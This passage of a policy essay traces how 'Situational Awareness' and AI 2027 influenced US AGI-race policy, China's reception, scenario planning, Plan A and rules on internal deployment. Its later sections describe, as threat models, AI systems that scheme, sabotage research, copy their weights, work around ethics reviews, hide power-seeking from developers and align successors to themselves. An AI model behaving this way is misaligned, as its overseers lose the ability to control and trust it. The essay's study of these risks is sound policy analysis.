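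The Commission cited no source for the AGI recommendation, and the first 168 of the chapter's more than 620 endnotes, which cover its discussion of chips and computing power, do not mention Aschenbrenner. The recommendation has the same goal, rival and historical analogy as his essays, but differs on almost everything else he wanted from the project. He wanted guarded sites, protected model weights and a lead large enough to allow a pause for safety, whereas the Commission's two steps concern money and supplies.

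Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea for the proposal to his fellow commissioners, and he did not mention the essays. He argued that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", that the United States should get there first, and that it should always assume China might be further ahead than intelligence agencies know. Kuiken could have read Aschenbrenner and not said so, but his account is the best direct evidence available of where the proposal came from, and it suggests he was already worried about being surprised by China.

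Kuiken's argument gained some support two months later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that startled American investors. But they were surprised by how good a company's model was, which is little evidence about whether the Chinese government had an AGI project. Also, under Kuiken's rule that the United States must assume China is ahead of whatever American spies report, no intelligence finding could ever count against racing.

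Kuiken and Aschenbrenner also meant different things by "Manhattan Project." Kuiken described the original, along with the Apollo programme, as a set of contracts with industry, and left the details of an AGI version to the executive branch. Aschenbrenner imagined the core researchers working at a secure government site. Each description fits part of the history, since the Army directed the wartime project and hired companies such as DuPont to build and run its plants. A legislator could vote for Kuiken's version while finding Aschenbrenner's alarming.

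### What later policy kept

Neither version has come about, but three of Aschenbrenner's themes appear in later federal policy: the race with China, the protection of model weights, and a leading role for the government. The race is the most prominent. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a plan to achieve global dominance in AI, largely by building data centres and power plants faster, removing regulations and exporting American AI to allies. Reaching AGI or superintelligence first is not one of its stated goals.

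The Action Plan's approach to security only partly overlaps with Aschenbrenner's. The administration promised to help AI companies protect their work from hackers and disloyal insiders, and proposed highly secure data centres for military and intelligence agencies. It also encouraged companies to publish the weights of some models for anyone to download. Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the most capable models, which is compatible with promoting the release of weaker ones. But he also expected officials to treat AI research itself as a national secret, which goes far beyond the plan.

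The Commission had been warier of published weights. It observed that OpenAI could cut off Chinese users in July 2024 because its models were closed, and that nobody could do the same with a model that Chinese companies had already downloaded. The Action Plan gave more weight to the risk that the world would build on Chinese open models if American ones were not available. Both positions follow from wanting to beat China, so that goal alone does not settle what a government should do about published weights.

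President Trump compared AI to the Manhattan Project in the November 2025 executive order that launched the Genesis Mission. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models in one platform. Scientists would use it to train models for particular fields and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department grew out of the Manhattan Project and still runs laboratories founded for it, so officials had a reason to make the comparison even if they had not read Aschenbrenner.

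The Genesis Mission resembles Aschenbrenner's forecast in one important respect, because it is a federal effort to automate research. But it applies AI to fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials, and finding a better battery does not in itself improve the agent that found it. The mission therefore lacks the feedback loop on which his whole argument depends. It also leaves the leading AI companies in private hands, as partners of the national laboratories. Calling this science programme the start of "The Project" would overstate the resemblance.

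| | Race with China | Security of weights | Who builds the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | To superintelligence | Protection against the most capable spies | Companies absorbed into a government project |
| The Commission's recommendation | To AGI | Not among the two steps | Companies under government contract |
| AI Action Plan | For dominance in AI generally | Help for companies, alongside support for open weights | Private companies |
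| Genesis Mission | For leadership in science and technology | Federal security rules for the platform | Private companies, with the government building scientific models |

Days after taking office, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and two other firms to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years. The New Atlantis described it as a step towards Aschenbrenner's project. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4% of GDP a year at their peaks, or roughly $100 billion in today's economy, and Stargate would cost about the same a year. But Stargate's money is private, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about seven times that $100 billion in 2026 without any government project. This is a reason to doubt that the government has to run an effort on this scale.

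Policy has also moved away from Aschenbrenner's views in places. Dubach notes that commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response Aschenbrenner expected. An administration that believed superintelligence would be a decisive weapon within two years would probably not relax limits on the chips needed to build it. Officials seem to have adopted the language of a race more readily than this belief, which made the race so urgent for Aschenbrenner.

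### Whether a project would provoke sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, while accepting much of Aschenbrenner's reasoning. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies. They agreed that superintelligence could give one country overwhelming power, and concluded that other countries would therefore try to stop the United States from building it.

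Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider how the American project would look from Beijing. China would be at the Americans' mercy if they succeeded and kept control of the AI, and might be threatened along with everyone else if they lost control of it. Chinese leaders therefore have a strong motive to stop the project whichever outcome they expect, and they could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs before considering physical attacks. The three expect this to produce a standoff in which no state tries to pull decisively ahead, because its rivals would disable its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

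They would rather the United States preserve this standoff, keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and strengthen its own economy and chip manufacturing. Aschenbrenner would approve of much of that list, but he disagrees with them about whether a country should try to win outright.

*Panda vs. Eagle* made the same objection more briefly several months earlier. It quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and replies that China and Russia would probably attack first to avoid subjugation. This reply is strong because it does not rely on any premise Aschenbrenner rejects. A larger expected military advantage gives a rival more reason to destroy the system before it is ready.

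Much of this objection also applies to private development. If Chinese leaders believed that OpenAI was about to build superintelligence, they would have little reason to feel safer just because the company was private, since the threat to them is one country's monopoly. A public programme would make matters worse mainly by declaring that monopoly national policy and by gathering the work at fewer sites, which are easier to find and attack.

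Defenders of a project can answer that the risk of war should deter any attack on American soil beyond hacking, and that a hardened government site would resist hacking better than a company's offices. These answers are fair if Chinese leaders think they can live with an American lead, but much weaker if they believe Aschenbrenner, because a government that expects to lose everything has less to fear from a war.

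### Whether writing about a race creates one

A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much AI safety work, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". The mechanism is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose each country values an outcome in which both hold back at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If the United States puts the chance that China holds back at q, then holding back is worth 4q on average and racing is worth

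3q + 2(1 − q) = q + 2.

Holding back is better for the United States only if q, the probability that China also holds back, is above two-thirds. An American government that puts q at 75% will hold back, but if a persuasive essay lowers its estimate to 60%, it will race. China then sees the United States racing and races too, which seems to confirm the essay. Both countries end up with a payoff of 2 when they could have had 4.

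Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner gains a decisive and safe advantage. Racing is then worth 3q + 2, which is more than 4q whatever China does. Both countries would have raced anyway, so the essay changes nothing. Aschenbrenner and his critics therefore disagree largely about whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint. The military dominance he expects raises the value of racing alone, while sabotage and loss of control lower it.

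The critics' fear has a historical precedent. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and these warnings helped justify a large build-up of American missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a few missiles that could reach the United States.

The evidence about China's intentions in 2024 was mixed. *Panda vs. Eagle* reports that Zhu Songchun, the director of a state-backed programme to develop AGI, opposed restraint. It also reports that President Xi had sent a letter of praise to Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist who warns of catastrophic risks, and had put AI risk high on the agenda of a Communist Party meeting in July. An American race to AGI could have weakened Yao's side of the argument. USCC found that China took part in safety talks but had made no firm commitment to limit military AI.

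Products have probably done more than essays to start whatever race exists. According to USCC, Chinese commentators called the defeat of China's best Go player by Google's AlphaGo in May 2017 a "Sputnik moment", and the government issued its national AI strategy two months later. ChatGPT surprised the Chinese industry again in late 2022. Chinese leaders could see that American companies were ahead without reading Aschenbrenner. A programme that Congress funded expressly to race them to AGI would be a much clearer signal than anything a private citizen could publish, so the charge of starting a race is more serious against the Commission than against him.

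In their defence, the commissioners argued that complacency was the greater danger. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, told Axios that he worried less about light regulation than about the United States being "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead. When the interviewer asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. That is a good answer to the question of which government should have a controllable AGI, but it doesn't address the fear that neither would control it.

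Aschenbrenner had a better defence than the commissioners, because he wanted to use part of the lead to work on safety. Aaronson told Goldman he worried that people in Washington who wanted to speed up regardless of the consequences would use the essays even if Aschenbrenner disagreed with them. The Commission's recommendation fits that worry, since it calls for a race and contains no plan for using the lead.

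### The fund

Aschenbrenner also earns money if investors come to share his view of AI. He launched his hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, when he published the essays. Its first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Goldman reported in October 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. It buys shares in chip, infrastructure and power companies and bets against industries that AI may leave behind.

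Government decisions can directly affect such a fund. In its filing for the first quarter of 2025, the fund disclosed about $459 million in Intel call options, which gain value when Intel's share price rises. The price climbed that summer after the federal government invested in the company and Nvidia followed with $5 billion. There is no evidence that Aschenbrenner influenced or foresaw the government's decision, but he advises policymakers on a technology whose public funding could make him richer.

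Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and former roommate of Aschenbrenner's, defended the fund to Goldman as a way of gaining a credible voice in finance. He summed up Aschenbrenner's position as "literally putting my money where my mouth is", and a spokesperson said Aschenbrenner had invested almost all of his net worth. This is good evidence that Aschenbrenner believes his forecasts about AI spending, and it makes it unlikely that he invented them to attract clients. It is much weaker evidence for his policies, because the investments could pay off whether or not a government project made anyone safer.

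Some critics add that the fund speeds up the race by supplying capital, but it is too small for this to be a major concern. Even if all $1.5 billion went into new data centres, it would be about 0.2% of what the four largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026, and a fund that buys listed shares mostly pays other investors for them. His influence on officials matters more, and they could only partly check his advice against his investments. American hedge funds must disclose many of their holdings in US-listed shares, but the public filings leave out short positions and most foreign investments.

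## How AI 2027 reached officials and changed how governments use scenarios

*AI 2027* has a named reader in Vice President JD Vance, who brought the scenario up himself seven weeks after its publication, whereas most of the officials who may have read "Situational Awareness" are unnamed. It is much harder to establish what Vance took from *AI 2027*.

### The launch

More than 100 people had commented on *AI 2027* before it came out, so reporters could find experts who already knew the text. Alexander had rewritten the team's drafts as a story, which readers could follow even if they would never open a technical supplement. The *New York Times* covered the launch, and Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed the scenario for three hours with Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Aschenbrenner the year before.

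A few weeks later, AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 views of the Patel interview. Team members had given talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Kokotajlo had appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast Hard Fork and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and he and Lifland had recorded an episode with Lawfare. Through these shows, the team reached technology enthusiasts, Republican voters and national-security lawyers within the same month.

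Many of the visitors probably read only the opening of AI 2027. In July 2026, Rodriguez and Cox described the scenario as "read by millions" but gave no source for the number.

The team kept the discussion going by publicising its critics and offering them bets. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. He gets $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong. The team joked on its blog that it was "giving money away to Jan", although the bet favours the team if it has more than an 11% chance of winning.

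Another critic, Max Harms, thought AI 2027 was wrong to expect basically sane and predictable AI policy from the Trump administration. Its authors replied that the administration had just turned against letting China buy Nvidia's H20 chips, so it could sometimes take good advice about AI. The administration later loosened export controls, which weakens their example.

### What Vance said

Vance made his remark in an interview with Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist. RealClearReligion (2025) listed the interview on 21 May and described it as being about deportations, tariffs and faith. Six days earlier, Douthat (2025) had published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a conversation with Kokotajlo. The blogger thezvi quotes Vance's comments on AI at length in *AI #117*.

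Vance said he worried that people might soon wake up in a world without cybersecurity, where no bank account was safe, and that AI might disrupt communications from space. He added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," though he had not listened to the podcast. Douthat told him that if he had read the paper, he had got the gist.

Vance named neither the scenario nor its author, but we can safely infer both because Douthat had recently interviewed Kokotajlo. Douthat didn't ask whether Vance had read the whole text, one ending or only the first few pages. Vance skipped the podcast, so he missed Kokotajlo's explanation that 2028 now seemed more likely than 2027.

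Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He feared that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He then discussed what Pope Leo could contribute.

thezvi found this answer better than expected and treated it as an opening bid from someone who might accept a pause if China paused too. That is a generous reading of "I don't know", but Vance did take the question seriously. He could easily have dismissed the idea of AI getting out of control as science fiction.

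However, his reason for hesitating is the same reason that leads to disaster in the scenario. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 largely because it fears losing its lead to China. The authors meant this as a warning, but a reader can come away more afraid of China than of the AI. Their good ending doesn't fully correct that impression, because the United States still wins.

Vance probably did not get his fear of China from *AI 2027*, since American officials had viewed new technologies as a contest with China for years. In February 2025, two months before the scenario was published, he told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). His answer to Douthat was more open. The scenario may have contributed to the change, but so may the setting, because a long conversation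 with a columnist allows more doubt than a speech to foreign governments.

Vance told Douthat that he expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in jobs. He thought AI would let truck drivers work better hours and sleep more, and he cited bank tellers as workers who had survived automation. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* objects that the number of bank tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. It credits Vance with engaging with AI more than Trump and most Democrats, but says he avoided specific questions about the downsides.

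Vance expected slow change, which is hard to reconcile with *AI 2027*. He was concerned about hacking, a danger the scenario also describes, but he said nothing in these exchanges about AI automating AI research. He seems to have taken some of the scenario's dangers seriously without accepting its main argument.

### Signs of an effect on policy

In mid-2025 a reader commenting on AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that Vance already knew about *AI 2027* and asked, "has anything changed?" Little had changed by July, when the White House's AI Action Plan continued the policies the administration had favoured before Vance mentioned the scenario.

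A second official, senior White House policy adviser Sriram Krishnan, was angry when the authors moved their dates later and felt he had been sold a false story, according to Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Marcus had criticised *AI 2027* from the start as a work of fiction, so he was not a neutral source. But if his account is right, the title did the authors real harm, because a busy official is more likely to remember the year in it than their later median dates.

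Vance's concern about AI became much more visible in April 2026. On a call with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft, he said that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could be used to attack small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that everyone needed to work together. This account comes from people familiar with the matter, cited in a press report reposted by Sarkari Forms. The report attributes his concern partly to a White House briefing on what the latest models could do. Platformer also says a new model led the administration to reconsider its view that fears about AI were exaggerated.

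*AI 2027* may have prepared Vance for that briefing. In the scenario, officials pay attention to Agent-2 mainly because it can hack, and Vance had talked about the end of cybersecurity just before he mentioned the paper. But people had worried about AI hacking long before *AI 2027*, and a briefing about a real model that finds software vulnerabilities is enough to explain the call. The timing also suggests that scenarios have limited influence, since Vance knew the story for almost a year without any visible effect on policy, whereas the administration responded to Mythos within weeks.

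His later statements add little evidence. In May 2026 he told NBC News that he had read "bits and pieces" of Pope Leo's encyclical on AI and found them profound (America, 2026). In June, discussing AI on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he worried most about surveillance and about the rich getting much richer, and doubted that AI would cause mass unemployment (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He mentioned neither *AI 2027* nor a pause in that part of the conversation.

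He also suspected company leaders of making frightening predictions as "a form of viral marketing", since people would assume that a frightening product works. *AI 2027* was not written by a company that sells a model, so the charge doesn't apply to it directly, but someone who believes the charge will be slower to trust any warning about powerful AI.

Vance added that Trump liked the idea of the government owning a stake in AI companies, like a sovereign wealth fund. Such a stake would give the public some of the profits, but it would do nothing about the secrecy in *AI 2027* unless it came with a right to inspect the companies' internal models. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how Vance's views would translate into policy.

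### Congress and the crisis games

Congress debated AI in the months after *AI 2027* appeared. In *AI #123*, thezvi called a June 2025 House hearing hopeful. Days later, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a large budget bill. thezvi thought the moratorium had come close to passing and had failed because Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew from a compromise.

The vote kept state rules for AI companies possible, but the 99 senators could have opposed the moratorium for reasons other than fear of an intelligence explosion, such as protecting children, musicians or the powers of the states. Crediting *AI 2027* with the result would require a statement from a senator or an aide that it had changed a vote.

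AI Futures Project also tried to reach policymakers through tabletop exercises like those that had helped shape AI 2027. After the launch, it announced more exercises and invited people involved in AI policy to take part. An exercise demands more of an official than a story does. Someone playing the president can't say "I don't know" when asked whether to pause AI development, because the other players are waiting for a decision. The official then sees how a rival or an ally responds to that decision.

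But the organisers choose how fast AI improves and whether it is hiding anything. If most games end in a race, this may show that races are hard to avoid, or only that the organisers set up a race. The invitation alone is not evidence of influence either, since "people involved in AI policy" includes lobbyists and think-tank researchers as well as officials. A game would have a documented effect if a participant later changed an emergency plan, asked for new powers or publicly explained what the game taught them.

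### Readers in China

China's government is the main rival in *AI 2027*, so its reaction would matter almost as much as Washington's. The available evidence concerns journalists and internet users rather than the government. A search of Chinese-language platforms, mostly covering 4 to 7 April 2025, found nine articles, discussions and videos.

The most prominent Chinese coverage of AI 2027 was an article on Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream news sites. Its timeline of the scenario left out the Chinese company DeepCent, the theft of Agent-2 and the race with the United States. A 46-minute excerpt from the Patel interview, with Chinese subtitles, also stopped before the section on China. Bloggers with few readers wrote more freely. One covered the theft and the secret deal between the American and Chinese AIs, but referred to China by a nickname. Another called the whole scenario science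 fiction and could then describe even the passages on Taiwan.

The liveliest discussion was on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where a thread about the scenario had over 155,000 views. Some users took it seriously because of Kokotajlo's record. Others suspected it was meant to influence US policy, and many objected to its portrayal of China as the villain. One blogger on Tencent News jokingly asked whether China, which "wakes up" in mid-2026 in the scenario, had already done so ahead of schedule.

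The *AI 2027* website itself was accessible in China without special software, although it describes a coup against the Communist Party. The authorities may not have regarded a race to superintelligence as a sensitive subject, but they could equally have failed to notice a long English text that few people in China were reading. The only full Chinese translation found had 105 views. The cuts are just as ambiguous, because an author, an editor or a censor could have made them.

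Nine items from a few days cannot establish how Chinese officials see AGI, but they show that a text written to warn both countries can reach Chinese readers without its warning about the race. A Chinese reader who saw only the edited timeline would learn that AI might become dangerous in 2027, but not that fear of China is the Americans' main reason for refusing to stop in the scenario.

### One detailed story or several futures

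Governments were using AI scenarios before *AI 2027*, and there is no good evidence that it changed how they use them. The UK's Government Office for Science published five in 2023, including one in which AI falls short of expectations, and updated its scenarios in June 2026. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also presents five scenarios, and finished collecting its material in the month *AI 2027* came out.

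A set of scenarios, unlike a single best guess, lets an official ask how a proposed law would work in several possible futures. A law that helps in four of five futures and does little harm in the fifth is robust, even if nobody knows which future is coming. An official who relies on one scenario may end up with a law that works only if events match it.

A set of scenarios can also include separate futures for the shocks that a story made up of likely events leaves out. AI Futures Project gave as examples a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest.

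One of the nine yes-or-no questions in CFG's set is whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, which is roughly what Agent-2 does in January 2027. The question makes officials consider both answers, whereas *AI 2027* examines only what follows from a yes. But it barely covers the months when a company knows the answer and the government does not.

A single detailed story has the advantage of exposing specific problems. In *AI 2027*, for example, a narrow definition of deployment keeps the British institute from learning about Agent-3. A short description of a future with "strong cooperation between companies and governments" could easily hide that problem, but it becomes obvious once an author has to decide what the institute knows in May.

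Officials who are given a set of futures also have to supply the probabilities themselves. Suppose a rule about unreleased models would do 10 units of good in one future, where AI automates research, and 1 unit of harm in each of the other four. If all five are equally likely, the rule's average benefit is 1.2 (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). If automated research has only a 5% chance, the average is −0.45, so the rule does more harm than good. It breaks even at a chance of about 9%. Officials who see five futures side by side can easily treat them as equally likely without deciding to, and in this example that assumption determines whether the rule looks worthwhile.

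The two methods work well together. A ministry could use a set of futures to choose policies that do not depend on one forecast being right, then write out the most dangerous future month by month to find loopholes in those policies.

### From prediction to recommendation

The AI Futures Project began to recommend this second step, which it called *scenario scrutiny*. It involves testing a proposal by describing in detail what would happen if it were adopted. The author has to say who would enforce the rule, how companies would try to get around it, and what would happen when a rival refused to follow it. The quality of the result still depends on the author's judgement, but readers can see where the author relied on it.

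One of Kokotajlo's current proposals is an example of what the method can produce. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he suggested that companies might have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development. In the projections for *AI 2027*, customers get about 20% by the end of 2027, so the rule would cut computing power for research to a quarter of what it was. The scenario's supplements estimate that a cut to a tenth would slow research to 40% of its pace. On the same curve, a cut to a quarter would slow it to about 58%.

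The rule would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent one. If AI were making research four times as fast, a company that obeyed the rule would still progress at 2.3 times the ordinary pace. Writing a scenario of the next few months also raises the question of who counts as a customer, because a company could sell computing power to a partner that does the company's research, much as OpenBrain redefines deployment.

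The AI Futures Project spent most of the year before July 2026 on a scenario of this kind, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles to Rodriguez and Cox. Countries would avoid an intelligence explosion to buy time for safety research. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, but keep conversations with customers private. Other companies and countries would be allowed to catch up, so that nobody had a monopoly. The arrangement would also be reversible. If the deal collapsed after several years, countries would destroy the data centres built since it began, because otherwise they would resume the race with 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

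The plan depends on each side being able to check whether the other is cheating. The authors estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in data centres large enough to declare and inspect. The first inspection devices would cost less than $10 billion, about 1% of what four American companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. The authors argue that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

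That argument is convincing while the open projects are still advancing. But Plan A also pauses them in the mid-2030s, once their AI matches the best human experts. A secret project could then slowly catch up, using everything the open projects had published. Inspectors would have to find it before it caught up, so how long the pause can safely last depends on how well they can detect small projects.

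The promise to destroy new data centres has a similar weakness. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 because AI does most of the work. By then those data centres would be running the economy, and a government might refuse to destroy them even if the deal collapsed. The prospect of such an enormous loss could discourage both sides from breaking the deal, but only if both believed the data centres would be destroyed.

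Kokotajlo also has an answer to the question Vance asked Douthat in 2025. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. This argument is good for a short American slowdown but weaker for a long one. A country copying the leader loses speed as it catches up. However, China was only about seven months behind by one estimate, and once it caught up, it would have to make its own discoveries but would no longer depend on following the United States.

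The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%, so the chance that the plan is adopted and catastrophe is avoided is about 4% to 17%. He compared the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but defended it by arguing that the alternatives are worse.

The early reception was mixed. Semafor reported criticism from people who want AI to develop faster, but noted that the plan would still allow rapid growth. In its footnotes, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year. Semafor found the politics less believable and compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside greed and self-interest. Kokotajlo replied that the team had aimed for careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped people with more political skill would turn it into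 something inspiring.

A commenter on the announcement objected that politicians in Plan A accept by 2028 that superintelligence is coming, yet leave it to private companies. The commenter thought that presidential candidates competing to sound tough on AI would soon propose taking the companies over, and that existing law might allow it. Such a takeover would be close to the project Aschenbrenner predicted, and the authors should have a scenario for it. A president who controlled the companies could sign a deal with China more easily, but would also have the concentrated power that Plan A is meant to prevent.

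Another objection is that the plan could do harm if AI advances more slowly than expected. Alexander wrote that if AI brought only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he would be wrong about everything and none of this would matter. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that people who regard AI as a normal technology recommend different preparations, and asked how the plan would adapt. If superintelligence was never close, inspections would waste some money, but strict limits on research could delay new medicines for years. Governments could reduce the risk of such delays by building the inspection system now and limiting research only if independent measurements showed that it was accelerating.

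## What policy writing on internal deployment took from the scenarios

Since early 2025, several research organisations have proposed rules for AI models that companies use internally but have not released. Many of these rules would have changed the events in *AI 2027*, and some read like a response to it. The resemblance does not show that anyone borrowed from a scenario, because people who worry about the same technology often reach the same conclusions independently.

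### A test for influence

Four kinds of evidence help distinguish borrowing from coincidence. A citation shows that the authors knew a text, but not that it changed their argument. A shared author or reviewer could have passed ideas from one text to the other, sometimes before either was published. A distinctive detail that appears in both texts, such as an unusual number or chain of events, is unlikely to be a coincidence. Timing can only rule out influence, when the text that supposedly borrowed was written first.

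A detail shared with a scenario is much stronger evidence that a policy paper drew on it if the detail rarely appears elsewhere. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a paper drew on *AI 2027*. If 90% of papers that drew on it would mention an intelligence explosion, and so would 60% of those that did not, finding such a mention raises the probability only to 60%. Finding a detail that would appear in 20% of the first group and 0.1% of the second raises it to over 99%.

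Most of the scenarios' main ideas are too common to pass this test. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion. An author who mentions a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" may have found the phrase in *AI 2027* or in the essay by Amodei, who coined it. Pilots and soldiers used the term "situational awareness" long before Aschenbrenner used it as a title.

Another way to judge a scenario's influence on a policy paper is to ask what the paper would lack if its writers had never seen the scenario. If it would lack only a footnote, the influence was real but small.

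### The case for rules before *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo was recommending policies while he worked on *AI 2027*. By about the spring of 2024, when the scenario was still a draft, he had also drafted "Training AGI in Secret", his case against secret development. In October 2024, almost six months before the scenario came out, he and the policy writer Dean Ball published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in *Time*. His interest in transparency therefore did not come from the finished scenario, and an official who agrees with him about it may have read the article but not the scenario.

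METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* appeared on 17 January 2025, 11 weeks before *AI 2027*. METR objected that companies and outside evaluators focused on testing models before public release. This approach suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but an AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model itself could sabotage research or copy its weights to other computers. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these.

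METR added that some of the danger begins with training. A company can withdraw a model from customers or stop its own staff from using it, but as long as the weights exist, someone can steal them. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, secure the weights of one model before building a more powerful one, and monitor what models do inside the company. It also wanted them to publish their policies for handling these risks and protect whistleblowers much better.

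These proposals address much of what goes wrong at OpenBrain, including the theft of Agent-2 and the sabotage by Agent-4. But METR cited neither scenario, and *AI 2027* had not yet been published. "Situational Awareness" had been out for seven months, and METR's worry about theft resembles Aschenbrenner's, though companies' safety policies already covered security by then.

METR's argument also does not depend on a forecast, since a model that helps people build biological weapons is worth stealing even if it never speeds up AI research. Governments can accept this argument more easily than *AI 2027* because officials do not have to believe in an intelligence explosion, let alone one in 2027.

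### "AI Behind Closed Doors"

Two weeks after *AI 2027*, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a much longer treatment of internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves, for much the same competitive reasons as OpenBrain, and gave a few real examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished its Voice Engine in late 2022 but did not make it available until early 2024. The startup Safe Superintelligence says its first product will be superintelligence.

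Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. In the first, a company tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system cuts training costs to a third, so the company gives it more computing power and more freedom. Ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its instructions then slow the research down, so the system learns to work around them, and each success reinforces the habit. Eventually it seeks power for its own sake and hides this from its developers. By the time they notice, it may have millions of copies running throughout the company and control over the models meant to replace it.

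This danger resembles Agent-4's plan in *AI 2027* to align its successor to itself, but Stix and colleagues adapted their example from a 2024 post by Alex Meinke and Marius Hobbhahn. Hobbhahn also co-wrote the report with Stix.

The second danger is a coup by people inside the company, which does not require the AI to have goals of its own. If better software alone can produce an intelligence explosion, the company need not build new data centres, so outsiders may see no warning. An executive and a few trusted researchers could use the system for harmless purposes at first, and later to manipulate the public or take over automated weapons. Stix and colleagues cite Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, not *AI 2027*, for the methods of a coup.

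In a numerical example from Stix and colleagues, ordinary research makes algorithms three times as efficient each year, and an AI system "triples" this to nine times. Ordinary research would achieve the same gain in two years (3 × 3), so the progress multiplier is 2, not 3 as "triples" might suggest, and a year's progress takes six months. A multiplier of 3, which Agent-2 provides in January 2027, would make algorithms 27 times as efficient in a year and fit a year's progress into four months. However, Stix and colleagues expect each new system to speed up research further.

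They propose that a company test every highly capable system before using it internally. A dedicated team would look for dangerous abilities and for *scheming*, covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. The team would report to a board of independent experts, or of government officials if the system affected national security. This board would decide whether the company could use the system, who could use it and for what. The company would share its test results with selected staff and agencies, prepare emergency plans with governments and give whistleblowers an anonymous channel.

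In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee first considers stopping Agent-4 after the company has come to depend on it. An independent board that had to approve Agent-4 before deployment would have found it easier to refuse, with less to lose. But it would have relied on tests that Agent-4 might know how to pass. Stix and colleagues recognise that scheming can invalidate every other safety test, and expect companies to eventually have to check whether their safeguards would hold against an undetected scheming model.

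The proposals differ most from Kokotajlo's on openness. He wanted to admit thousands of outside researchers, while Stix and colleagues would give the public only high-level information, partly to avoid intensifying the race. In AI 2027, OpenBrain briefs 50 officials on Agent-2, and this does not prevent the disaster. Informing a few agencies would therefore change the story very little, and much less than a board that could refuse permission.

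OpenBrain's agreement with the British institute fails because the company defines deployment as external. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and bills and found that most could cover internal use as well. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to systems that a developer supplies for its "own use". Recital 25 and Article 2(6) of the Act both exclude systems used solely for scientific research. Stix and colleagues argue that the recital cannot override the Act's binding articles, but this argument fails because Article 2(6) is one of them. Whether the Act covers an automated AI researcher may therefore depend on whether a company's work on its next product is solely scientific research.

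The strongest precedents in policy writing on internal deployment come from other industries. An American company that wants to test-market a new chemical has to tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum quantity and the maximum number of people exposed. A manufacturer needs a special certificate to test-fly a new aircraft. Both rules apply before the product goes on sale, and regulators adopted them without needing scenarios.

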